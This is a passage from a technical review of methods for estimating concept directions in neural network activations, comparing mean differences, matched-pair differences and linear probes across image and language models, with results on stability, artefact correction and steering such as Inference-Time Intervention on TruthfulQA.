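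These conditions determine the space that the directions span, but not the directions themselves. Two new axes that each mix sentiment and length would reproduce every difference equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore look for the axes along which the average pair changes the least often. Mixed axes require more changes, because a pair that differs only in sentiment would change along both. If the pairs are diverse enough, the axes with the fewest changes recover each $a_k$ up to scale and order.

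Their diversity condition requires that, for any two concepts $j$ and $k$, some kind of pair changes $j$ and leaves $k$ alone. Suppose the concepts are sentiment, topic and length, and every pair changes exactly two of them, with all three combinations present. The condition holds even though no pair isolates a single concept. It fails if sentiment never changes without topic, even if topic sometimes changes without sentiment. This one-sided dependence is weaker than the 100% agreement in the worked example, but it is enough to break the guarantee.

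The amounts of change must also vary continuously. An edit that switches a concept on or off by the same fixed amount every time doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the simplest matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues mention a weaker, more technical condition that is also sufficient. Their theorem also assumes exact linearity and an optimal solution to the fitting problem, but in practice they replace the count of changes with the sum of their absolute sizes.

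Mueller and colleagues tested these autoencoders on their generated sentences, and the correlation with the true labels stayed steady even when two concepts were fully correlated. This seems to be a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, possibly because they correlated one value of each concept, such as positive sentiment and science, so sentiment could still change between neutral and negative while the domain stayed the same.

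The plain average can fail to recover a direction even when the pairs contain enough information to identify it. Averaging $d$ over pairs gives $\sum_k\bar c_k\,a_k$, where $\bar c_k$ is the average change in concept $k$, counting pairs in which it doesn't change as zero. The matched-pair difference points along the sentiment direction only if the changes in topic and length average zero. A researcher can arrange this by making topic and length change in opposite directions equally often, even if every pair differs in topic or length.

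## Tests in which the true direction is known or controlled

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true direction before generating the activations and can then compare an estimate with it. Ordinary data doesn't allow this comparison because the true direction is unknown. Edited images come close to allowing it. If a program stamps a date on a photograph and changes nothing else, the difference between the activations for the original and stamped versions is the effect of the stamp on that photograph.

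Such edits are much easier with images than with text, because the same date stamp can be added to thousands of photographs, while making a sentence false means changing its words. Most of these tests therefore use image models and simple artefacts. It is an open question whether language models represent truth or honesty in the way image models represent a date stamp.

### Simulations in two dimensions

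Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared two kinds of concept vector. One is the weight vector of a linear model, which they fitted as a support vector machine and by logistic, ridge and lasso regression (lasso is like ridge but penalises the sum of the absolute weights). The other is the pattern, which they get by regressing each coordinate of the activation on the label. They prove that with two classes the pattern equals the class mean difference.

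In the simulations, the concept adds $(1,0)$ to half of the points, and every point has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in both coordinates. When one experiment multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000, the mean difference in that coordinate grows by a factor of 1,000, but an unpenalised logistic probe's weight on it shrinks by the same factor.

Without sampling error, both vectors would still point along $(1,0)$ after the rescaling. Suppose instead that sampling error makes both estimates $(1,0.1)$ before the rescaling, about 6° off. Afterwards the mean difference is $(1000,0.1)$, which is almost exact, while the probe is $(0.001,0.1)$, which is 89° off. Multiplying the second coordinate instead would reverse the result, with the mean difference 89° off and the probe almost exact. The experiment shows that both vectors depend on the units, but it happens to rescale the axis that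 favors the mean difference.

The experiment with a rotated distractor is more informative. It adds noise of variance 1 along the line $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$, so that the noise in the two coordinates becomes correlated unless τ is a multiple of 90°. The mean difference still tends to $(1,0)$. The probe tilts to cancel the distractor, by an angle θ with

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\lambda+\cos^2\tau}$$

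Pahde and colleagues derive the case λ = 0 for logistic regression and support vector machines, and the ridge formula given earlier adds the dependence on λ. The penalty has the same effect on the angle as more independent noise. For $\sigma^2=0.1$, an unpenalised probe is 40° from the concept direction at τ = 45° and 51° at τ = 60°, but with λ = 1 the angles are 17° and 18°.

A third simulation tests how such a tilt affects conclusions about a model. The model is a linear classifier with weights $(1,-1)$, and the concept moves the points along $(1,1)$, so the concept has no effect on the output. Moving the points along the mean difference correctly leaves the output unchanged at every angle of the distractor. Moving them along the support vector machine's weights raises or lowers the output depending on the angle, so a researcher using this vector could wrongly conclude that the model relies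 on the concept.

These results follow from the algebra if the concept adds the same vector to every activation. Edited images can help determine whether real networks come close enough to this assumption.

### Alignment with the effect of an edit

Pahde and colleagues built three image datasets in which they control the concept:

- **Skin lesions.** They stamped a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs.
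- **Bone age.** They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, in a collection of 12,611.
- **Synthetic birds.** They drew ten classes of cartoon bird, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all the other parts at random.

They trained three image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each dataset. For the check, they made pairs of images with and without the concept and recorded how the activation changed in each pair. In the bird images, they replaced the defining part with a random alternative, so the change recorded there is from other parts to the defining part.

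Their alignment score is the average cosine between the estimated direction $v$ and the change $d_i$ in each of $n$ pairs. For a $v$ of length 1 it equals

$$v^\top\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\right)$$

The score is largest when $v$ points along the sum of the normalised differences, which is the matched-pair estimator that Nguyen and Leng derived. Using this score therefore means treating a version of the matched-pair difference as the true direction and measuring how close the other estimators come to it. The best possible score is below 1 if the edit moves different images in different directions. For example, it is 0.71 if half of the changes lie 45° to one side of the average and half lie 45° to the other.

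The class mean difference aligned better with the edit than the support vector machine did in all 13 of VGG16's convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the support vector machine had the higher AUROC. The same pattern held for ridge, lasso and logistic regression, and in the other two networks. Rescaling the features before fitting brought the probes closer to the edit, but they were still less aligned with it than the mean difference was.

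The direction of a ridge probe approaches that of Δμ as λ grows, so the probe's lower alignment reflects the penalty that Pahde and colleagues used. With unscaled features, a large enough penalty would necessarily close the gap between the two.

The bird images can also be used to test what the network uses. A network that classifies them well has to rely on the defining part, because nothing else predicts the class. For each class, Pahde and colleagues computed the share of images on which an infinitesimal push along the estimated direction raises the class score. They then measured how far that share was from one half, so the highest possible value is 0.5. The mean difference reached 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the probes fell short. In ResNet18, every estimator reached 0.5.

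This measure ignores the size of the effect. It also ignores the sign, so a direction that reliably lowers the score would rate as highly as one that reliably raises it. It is still more closely related to steering than a cosine is, because the first-order effect of steering is this inner product between gradient and direction.

### Using the directions to correct a classifier

The classifiers trained on timestamps and brightened X-rays had learned to use them as shortcuts. To remove the shortcut, Pahde and colleagues trained each classifier for another ten epochs with an added penalty of $(g^\top v)^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. This pushes the network towards an output that doesn't respond to movement along $v$. They then inserted the artefact into every test image and measured accuracy, in percent:

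| Direction in the penalty | VGG16, bone | VGG16, skin | ResNet18, bone | ResNet18, skin | EfficientNet, bone | EfficientNet, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 28 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 55 |
| Lasso | 55 | 30 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 55 |
| Ridge | 61 | 31 | 67 | 55 | 49 | 55 |
| Logistic | 63 | 37 | 74 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Support vector machine | 70 | 36 | 73 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Class mean difference | 75 | 69 | 67 | 73 | 61 | 61 |

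Each figure has a standard error of about one point. The mean difference gave the best result in five of the six columns. In the sixth, bone age with ResNet18, it tied with the ridge probe and came seven points behind the logistic probe. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in that case other useful signals may correlate with the artefact's direction.

The clearest comparison is VGG16 on skin lesions, where all five directions had the same penalty weight. The ridge probe raised accuracy by 3 points, and the mean difference raised it by 41. Other comparisons are less clear. For EfficientNet on bone age, the ridge, logistic and support vector directions all received the largest weight in the search, so a wider search might have improved their results.

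Correcting along the mean difference sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76% for ResNet18 on skin lesions and from 79% to 74% for EfficientNet on bone age, whereas correcting along the ridge probe direction reduced it by one percentage point or less in these cases. For VGG16 on bone age, the ridge probe lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 71%, while the mean difference left it unchanged.

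The estimators differ less on artefacts that were already in the photographs. Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG16 for plasters, rulers and skin markings, and tested it on images onto which they had pasted these objects. Before correction, accuracy was 75%, 72% and 75% respectively, which left little to gain. It was 76%, 77% and 75% with the ridge direction, and 79%, 79% and 75% with the mean difference. The pasting relies on automatic outlines that are sometimes wrong, so I wouldn't read much into differences of two or three points.

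These results measure how well a direction works in a training penalty, which changes the network so that it stops responding to that direction. Steering instead shifts the activations and leaves the network as it is. Theory already favours the pattern for use in a penalty, and the results support that theory in real networks, but a direction that works well in a penalty could still be a weak steering vector.

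### SwordBench

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 ways of extracting a concept direction from image models, including the class mean difference, a difference of medians, a logistic probe, a linear support vector machine, two kinds of principal component and several methods built on sparse autoencoders. It does not test ridge regression, so the logistic probe is its closest substitute for the ridge probe.

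Two entries, PatCAV (the pattern vector of Pahde and colleagues) and FastCAV, are the same as the mean difference when the groups are of equal size. The three vectors have cosines above 0.99 with one another, so their identical scores count as one result.

Zaigrajew and colleagues use DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, which turn an image into a single vector. They train a small classifier on that vector, then remove the vector's component along the concept direction. They call this steering, but it is the operation introduced earlier as ablation. They prefer it because it needs no choice of strength. Editing the final vector also avoids choosing a layer or token. However, no later layers of the model process the edited vector, as they would if the edit were made in the middle of a language model.

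Some tests use exact counterfactual pairs, meaning the same image with and without the concept. In one dataset the concept is a translucent word printed over the image, which can mislead a classifier, and in another it is a corruption such as shot noise (a grainy speckle) or glass blur. Directions are estimated from 500 such pairs, so the mean difference here is a matched-pair difference.

Knowing the clean image makes it possible to score the repair. If $A_0$ is the accuracy on clean images, $A_1$ the accuracy on altered ones and $A_2$ the accuracy on altered ones after ablation, the share of the damage that remains is

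$$\frac{A_0-A_2}{A_0-A_1}$$

A value of 0 means full recovery, 1 means no improvement and anything above 1 means that the ablation made matters worse. For SigLIP the results were as follows, with detection measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Direction | Detection, "husky" on cats | Damage left | Detection, "church" on goldfish | Damage left | Damage left, shot noise | Damage left, glass blur |
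|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Logistic probe | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Matched-pair difference | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Principal component of the pair differences | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

For the word "church", ranking the methods by detection nearly reverses their ranking by how little damage they leave. The support vector machine detects the word best but leaves 69% of the damage, while the matched-pair difference detects it clearly less well and leaves 19%. For "husky", the three main methods detect the word equally well, yet the probes leave roughly four times as much damage as the matched-pair difference does. We would expect this if the word adds a fairly constant vector to the activation, because ablating a filter can stop the original detector from working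 and still leave much of the concept in place.

The principal component repaired the most damage but had the worst detection score. That score may be misleading, because a reversed sign would hurt detection without affecting ablation. The ranking also doesn't hold in every setting, since the logistic probe achieved perfect repair in another of the benchmark's watermark settings.

Every method in the table fails on the corruptions, although the support vector machine, the logistic probe and the matched-pair difference all detect them perfectly. The matched-pair difference recovers 4% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and 9% of that lost to glass blur. Blur destroys detail that subtracting a direction can't restore, so the results in these two columns probably reflect the limits of ablation more than the quality of the estimators.

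Exact pairs don't exist for the benchmark's natural photographs. CelebA is a collection of portraits with labels such as "smiling" and "moustache". The classifier's task is to tell men from women, and Zaigrajew and colleagues estimate a direction for each of 39 other attributes by contrasting photographs that have the attribute with random ones that lack it. They measure collateral damage, which is how much ablation changes the classifier's accuracy on photographs without the attribute.

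On DINOv2's vectors, the class mean difference changed that accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average, the logistic probe by 0.35 and the support vector machine by 0.02. On a set of skin photographs, the changes were 9.0, 2.3 and 1.6 points, with wide error bars. The probes were also better detectors on both datasets. On CelebA, their average AUROC was 0.88, against 0.83 for the class mean difference.

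Confounds can account for much of the damage on CelebA. Of the people with a moustache, 99.96% have the label "male", so a mean difference for "moustache" against random faces also contains much of the difference between men and women. Ablating it removes information the classifier uses. The mean-difference vectors for the 39 attributes resemble one another, as expected if confounds are responsible. The average cosine between each vector and its nearest neighbour was 0.82, against 0.17 for the support vector machine's vectors.

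Part of the damage may come from how ablation edits the vectors. It sets the component along the direction to zero, even though photographs without the attribute may have an average component far from zero. Moving every photograph's vector that far can cause errors in a classifier trained on the original vectors.

The support vector machine's near-zero collateral damage on natural photographs could mean that it removed little of the attribute. Without counterfactuals, Zaigrajew and colleagues can't score how well an ablation removed the attribute from these photographs, and a direction that did nothing would have zero collateral damage. In the watermark tests, where they could score both, the support vector machine had no collateral damage but left 39% and 69% of the problem. The matched-pair difference had at most 0.08 points of collateral damage in those tests, which used exact pairs, but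 the same formula was the most damaging of the three with random negatives. The models and tasks also differ between the two settings, but I think the pairing is the most likely reason.

### Background directions along the continuum

Fel and colleagues varied the estimator continuously, whereas the tests above compare a few separate estimators. They used continuum regression, a family in which γ = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant, γ = 1 the mean difference and very large γ the first principal component. The concept was the background of a bird photograph, and they measured how well a penalty along each direction stopped a classifier from relying on the background.

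The images show birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can fit the labels from the background alone. The validation and test sets each contain 256 birds, and every bird appears once on each background. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from the validation set, so their mean difference is a matched-pair difference. The training images could not have supplied one, because no bird appears in them on both backgrounds.

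They left DINOv2 frozen and trained a linear or a nonlinear readout on its output, with a penalty on the average square of

$$(g^\top v)(h^\top v)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the readout. The score was the accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

At the Fisher end, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one, both lower than with a logistic probe. Accuracy climbed quickly as γ rose, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell as the direction turned towards the principal component. In the main experiments with a frozen DINOv2, the same penalty along the mean difference gave more than 95% for the linear readout and more than 94% for the nonlinear one.

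Fel and colleagues attribute the poor result at the Fisher end to variance. The Fisher discriminant gives large weights to coordinates in which the activations vary little, so a penalty along it still lets the readout use the background through the coordinates that vary a lot. Sampling error may also contribute, because an unpenalised regression fits 384 weights, one per activation coordinate, to only 512 validation images. A larger validation set might therefore improve the result at the Fisher end somewhat, even if the variance explanation is right.

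Ridge probes cover only the range from γ = 0 to γ = 1. Because the climb is steep there, a heavily penalised ridge probe should be much better than a lightly penalised one for this purpose, and could come close to the mean difference.

An ordinary ridge probe cannot reach γ > 1. In that range, the nonlinear readout gained at most about 1.5 points over the mean difference, near γ = 1.5, and the linear readout gained nothing. Each of the four test groups has 128 images, so 1.5 points is about two images. There is little reason to prefer γ = 1.5 to the mean difference, because the gain is so small and was taken from the best point on a curve. The mean difference is also the only direction on the plateau with a closed formula.

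## How much each direction changes with the sample

Each estimator would give a somewhat different vector on a second batch of reviews. If the two vectors are far apart, interpreting or steering with either one is risky. In the studies below, the mean difference changes less from sample to sample than a logistic probe does, although it is often the worse classifier. None of these studies tests a ridge probe in the sense used here, so the logistic probe stands in for it.

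### Split-half agreement

The usual check is to split the labelled data at random into two halves, estimate the direction on each half, and take the cosine between the two vectors. The average cosine over many random splits is the split-half agreement. Related texts should stay in the same half. If several pairs about the same film are divided between the halves, both vectors will partly reflect that film, which raises their cosine for a reason unrelated to the concept.

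For the matched-pair difference we can work out what agreement to expect. Let $d_\infty$ be the vector that the average would reach with unlimited pairs, and let $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_d)$ be the variance of the pair differences, summed over all coordinates. An average over $n$ pairs has an expected squared length of $\lVert d_\infty\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_d)/n$. The noise in the two halves is independent, so their expected inner product is just $\lVert d_\infty\rVert^2$. With $n$ pairs in each half, the agreement is therefore roughly

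$$r\approx\frac{1}{1+c/n},\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_d)}{\lVert d_\infty\rVert^2}$$

The constant $c$ is the noise in one pair relative to the signal. Good pairing lowers $c$ by cancelling the content that the two examples share, as the variance formula for pairs implies.

The estimate from each half of the data has a cosine of about $\sqrt r$ with $d_\infty$, and the estimate from all the data has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$. If the cosine $r$ between the two half-sample estimates is 0.5, each is about 45° from $d_\infty$ and the full estimate is about 35° from it. The full estimate can therefore still be usable when the agreement between the halves looks poor.

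Agreement measures noise but not confounds, so it can be high even when $d_\infty$ is not the concept direction. In the earlier example where 80% of the positive reviews were long, the class mean difference was 31° from the sentiment direction. With a million reviews, the two halves would agree almost perfectly, and both would still be 31° off. An estimator that ignored the data and always returned the same vector would have an agreement of exactly 1.

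### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half agreement for sentiment in three languages. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages written by native speakers, four on each of 25 topics. In each pair, one message expresses pleasure and the other annoyance about the same thing. They ran the messages through three sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and AfroLlama, a model for African languages.

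They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, which they split into halves of seven and eight topics (28 and 32 pairs). They chose the layer where the mean difference agreed best with itself, considering only layers where the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine below 0.15 with a length direction. To compute the length direction, they averaged the two activations in each pair and subtracted the mean for short pairs from the mean for long ones.

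When AfroLlama's activations for Yoruba were averaged over all tokens, the sentiment direction at the layer with the best agreement was stable, with an agreement score of 0.943. It was still wrong, because it was almost identical to the length direction (cosine 0.997).

For the comparison between estimators, they fitted a logistic probe to each half at the same layer, using standardised coordinates, and converted the weights back. With the activation at the last token, the agreements were:

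| Model | English, mean difference | English, logistic probe | Hausa, mean difference | Hausa, logistic probe | Yoruba, mean difference | Yoruba, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.858 | 0.516 | 0.708 | 0.298 | 0.105 | −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.764 | 0.292 | 0.432 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.812 | 0.397 | 0.609 | 0.148 | 0.216 | 0.116 |
| AfroLlama | 0.741 | 0.481 | 0.590 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.133 |

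The mean difference was more stable than the other estimator in all 12 of these cases and in all 11 that used an average over tokens instead. The 95% interval for the gap in stability excluded zero in 17 of the 23 cases. For Yoruba in the smallest model, neither estimator found a direction that carried over from one half to the other.

In the same model, a logistic probe trained on the ten selection topics still worked to some extent on the Yoruba messages, classifying 62.5% of them correctly (interval 54% to 72%), compared with 98.3% of the English ones. This fits Jung's result that a direction can be far from the true one and still classify new examples.

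Said and colleagues give two caveats about the ranking. They chose the layers based on how stable the mean difference was, and did not search for the layers where the probe is most stable. They also kept the probe's penalty fixed. A much stronger penalty would turn the probe into a mean difference with rescaled coordinates, which would presumably bring its agreement across samples closer to the mean difference's.

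The differences between languages are harder to interpret because models split Yoruba words into more tokens than English ones (about 2.6 to 2.9 per word, against 1.1) and were probably also trained on far less Yoruba. Each language had three writers who each covered their own topics, so splitting the data by topic also partly splits it by writer.

The study also shows how to tell noise from a real difference between two datasets. Suppose native writing and machine translations from English have split-half agreements of $r_1$ and $r_2$. If both had the same underlying direction, the cosine between the two full estimates should be about

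$$\sqrt{\frac{2r_1}{1+r_1}\cdot\frac{2r_2}{1+r_2}}$$

For Yoruba in AfroLlama this comes to 0.57, but the measured cosine was 0.16. The 95% interval for the shortfall is 0.22 to 0.61, so noise within the two samples is unlikely to explain it. The two sets of texts seem to have different sentiment directions, and collecting more texts of either kind wouldn't make those directions match.

### Tuning the penalty of a logistic probe

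A fixed penalty may put the probe at an unfair disadvantage. RAPTOR, the ridge-penalised logistic regression of Gao and colleagues, avoids this problem, but it is a logistic probe rather than a ridge probe.

RAPTOR standardises every coordinate with the training data's means and standard deviations, fits a probe at each value of λ on a grid, and keeps the λ with the best accuracy on validation data. It then refits on the training and validation data together. Because there are more examples, it lowers λ in proportion to keep the balance between the penalty and the total loss the same. Finally, it converts the weights back to the original coordinates and scales the vector to length 1.

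Gao and colleagues compared it with the class mean difference and a logistic probe with an untuned penalty, using six language models and six datasets.

| Estimator | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Logistic probe, untuned penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Class mean difference | 74.7% | 82.7% |

The accuracy gap between RAPTOR and the mean difference depends heavily on the dataset. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with each method at its best layer, RAPTOR scored 90.9% and the mean difference 83.4% on CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements. On statements about cities, they scored 99.9% and 99.3%. The mean difference had to use a threshold halfway between the class means, which may not be the best one, so some of its errors may come from the threshold rather than the direction.

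The stability test drops a random 20% of the examples, estimates the direction again, and repeats this 20 times. The score is the average absolute cosine between the resulting vectors. Averaged over layers, the median score was 0.90 for RAPTOR, 0.81 for the untuned probe, and higher than either for the mean difference. At each method's most stable layer, the scores for RAPTOR and the mean difference both rounded to 1.00.

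The ranking therefore holds when the probe's penalty is tuned and all layers are included, which partly addresses both caveats in the language study. However, RAPTOR chooses the penalty λ for accuracy, and a λ chosen for stability might score better on this measure.

These scores are much higher than split-half agreements because two samples that each keep 80% of the data mostly contain the same examples. For a mean difference with noise constant $c$ and $N$ pairs in total, the expected score is $(1+c/N)/(1+1.25\,c/N)$. If $c=N$, the expected score is 0.89, but the split-half agreement for the same data would be 0.33. A score of 0.90 in a test like this one is therefore not evidence that the direction would reappear in fresh data.

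The mean difference also needs the least compute, since it only takes averages. RAPTOR needs more than a single logistic fit because it searches over λ, but less than the two more elaborate methods in the comparison. These differences matter if a researcher wants a direction for every layer of a large model.

Gao and colleagues also report perfect steering, but in their main test, steering succeeds when the probe's own probability reaches 0.9999 or 0.0001. Adding a large enough multiple of a probe's weights to an activation always raises that probe's score, so this test provides little evidence about what the model does.

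### What theory says about the penalty

The same paper analyses λ in an idealised setting where activations are Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, and a logistic model with a true weight vector generates the labels. The numbers of examples $n$ and dimensions $d$ grow with the ratio $n/d$ fixed.

In this limit, the fitted weight vector has a component of length $a$ along the true direction and a component of length $s$ at right angles to it. Both settle on values that depend on $n/d$, the strength of the signal and λ. The cosine with the true direction is

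$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+s^2}}$$

and two probes fitted to separate samples have a cosine of about $a^2/(a^2+s^2)$, the square of that. Too small a penalty lets in a lot of the component at right angles, which is noise. The theory also predicts that the effect of λ need not go in one direction, so there is a reason to search for a value instead of making the penalty as large as possible.

In Gao and colleagues' formulas, stability and accuracy on new data both depend on λ only through the ratio $a/s$, and both rise with it. In this model, the λ that gives the most accurate probe therefore also gives the most stable one, although they describe λ as a way to balance accuracy against stability.

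On real activations, unlike in the idealised model, the mean difference is more stable than RAPTOR but less accurate, probably because real coordinates are correlated and have unequal variances. In the idealised model, the pattern and the filter point the same way, so the mean difference and the probe both estimate one direction and differ only in their noise. When the pattern and the filter point in different directions, the mean difference can converge quickly to the pattern and still be a mediocre classifier.

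Another prediction is that accuracy depends on $n/d$, so a model with twice as many dimensions needs about twice as many examples for the same accuracy. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples for 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the predicted and actual accuracies had a median rank correlation of 0.86. They took the best result over a grid of penalties, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it is.

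### The average of the differences against their principal component

The first principal component of the pair differences is the other common way to get a direction from matched pairs. In August 2026, Henry added a comparison of the two to *Geometric Evolution Maps*, covering 102 combinations of 17 concepts and six language models. Both estimators used the same training pairs at the same layer and were scored by AUROC on held-out texts. This tests how well each direction reads the concept, and the comparison did not include steering.

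The average difference was better by 0.007 at a late layer, where its direction no longer changed much between layers, and by 0.0045 at the layer where the classes were furthest apart. It was slightly better in every model. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.99.

The lead tended to increase with the angle between the vectors (rank correlation 0.84). This fits the earlier example in which wide variation between pairs pulled the principal component away from the average. Henry gives an average lead of 0.139 where the cosine was below 0.90 and 0.003 where it was at least 0.99. The size of the effect is less certain, because the leads reported for the separate groups average about 0.028 overall, several times the headline figures.

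The principal component's disadvantage was about the same with 10 training pairs as with 200. If it were only noisier, the gap should have shrunk with more data, so the component seems to converge to a different direction.

Henry also compared the average difference with a logistic probe on the same 102 combinations. The mean AUROC was 0.965 for the average difference and 0.998 for the probe. Most of that gap came from 22 combinations where the average difference scored below 0.95 and the probe was better by 0.119 on average. For threat severity, causation and authorization, the probe did as well as usual while the average difference did worse, so the activations did contain the information. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a poorly placed threshold can't explain the gap.

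### Agreement between pairs as a predictor of steering

Split-half agreement depends on how similar the individual pair differences are in direction. If all the pair differences have about the same length and an average cosine of ρ with each other, then $c=(1-\rho)/\rho$. An average cosine of 0.2 gives $c=4$, and an average cosine of 0.02 gives $c=49$.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether this kind of agreement predicts how well steering works. It used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, it computed the matched-pair difference from 250 pairs, recorded the average cosine between this vector and the individual pair differences, and used the vector to steer the model on 500 other questions.

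Datasets whose pairs gave more similar directions were easier to steer. The rank correlation was statistically significant for all three measures of steering: the size of the average effect, the dataset's rank when the steering strength varied, and the share of questions on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way. That share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. How well the two classes separate along the mean difference also predicted all three measures.

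Part of the correlation with effect size may come from the length of the vectors. Differences that point the same way have a longer average than differences that partly cancel, and the experiment added each vector without rescaling it, so datasets with good agreement tended to get longer vectors. Length is a less convincing explanation for the share of questions where the effect went the wrong way, because lengthening a vector shouldn't reverse the sign of a small effect.

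A second experiment in the same work casts doubt on whether closer agreement between pairs would improve steering. It compared vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When these instruction prompts had no prefilled answer, the pairs agreed so closely that, in most datasets, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Yet no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and vectors from different kinds had cosines with each other as low as 0.07. An instruction probably adds a similar change to every pair, including the effect of its own wording, which would raise the agreement even if the vector represented the behaviour no better.

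Low agreement is still a useful warning that a behaviour may be hard to steer. Checking for it takes no extra computation and can be done before anyone runs the model with the vector. But all 36 datasets used one model and one layer, so there is no general threshold to apply.

### How many pairs a direction needs

With the standard prompts, most of the 36 datasets reached a cosine above 0.9 with the 500-pair vector after 100 pairs and above 0.95 after 150. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these cosines. By the formula above, a dataset that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs has a $c$ of about 24, and the vectors from two separate samples of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86.

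Henry fitted the curve $1/(1+c/n)$ directly to split-half agreements and got a typical $c$ of 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for gemma-2-2b. Said and colleagues' English result for Gemma 4 E2B implies a $c$ of about 5. On this curve, agreement reaches 0.95 at $n=19c$.

| Data | $c$ | Agreement with 50 pairs per half | Pairs per half for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, typical concept | 3.3 | 0.94 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, English sentiment | 5.2 | 0.91 | 99 |
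| Llama 2 7B Chat, dataset that just reaches 0.95 | 24 | 0.67 | about 460 |
| gemma-2-2b, typical concept | 49 | 0.51 | about 930 |

The larger numbers are extrapolations. In a separate pilot, $c$ for gemma-2-2b was 81, which would mean about 1,500 pairs. The slowest concepts, such as deception, need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 even on the first fit. For the sentiment messages, more pairs on the same 25 topics would help less than the formula implies, because pairs on one topic aren't independent.

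With 250 pairs per concept, Henry found split-half agreements between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven models, but only 0.760 in gemma-2-2b. That model still represented the concepts, since a probe trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. A researcher who sees low agreement should therefore collect more pairs before concluding that the model represents the concept weakly.

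## Steering experiments that compare a probe with a mean difference

Researchers expect a mean difference to steer better than a probe mainly because of two studies from 2023. Both tried to change how a Llama model handles truth and falsehood, and in both the mean difference had more effect than the weights of a logistic probe. Later comparisons on other concepts mostly agree, but the size of the measured gap depends on how strongly each study steered the model and how it trained its probe.

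### Truthful answers in LLaMA-7B

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They built 5,918 question-answer pairs from the benchmark, labelled each answer true or false, and trained a logistic probe on every attention head. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

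They steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. To each of these heads' activations they added

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it and $\alpha$ is the strength. They tried the probe's weights, the class mean difference, a random direction and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses pairs of true and false answers without knowing which is which. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each direction.

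| Direction | α | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Loss on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Logistic probe | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Class mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |

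The "true and informative" score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment." Steering with the mean difference raised this score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe.

The mean difference also disturbed the model much more, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence on ordinary web text 4.5 times the probe's. For small pushes, the benefit should grow in proportion to the strength, and the divergence with its square. By this rough calculation, if the mean difference were scaled down to the probe's divergence of 0.06, it would have gained about 5.6 points, not far above the probe's 4.3. However, the search over $\alpha$ selected a weaker push for the probe, and Li and colleagues observe that the mean difference tolerates stronger pushes. If so, pushing harder along the probe would not have closed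 the gap.

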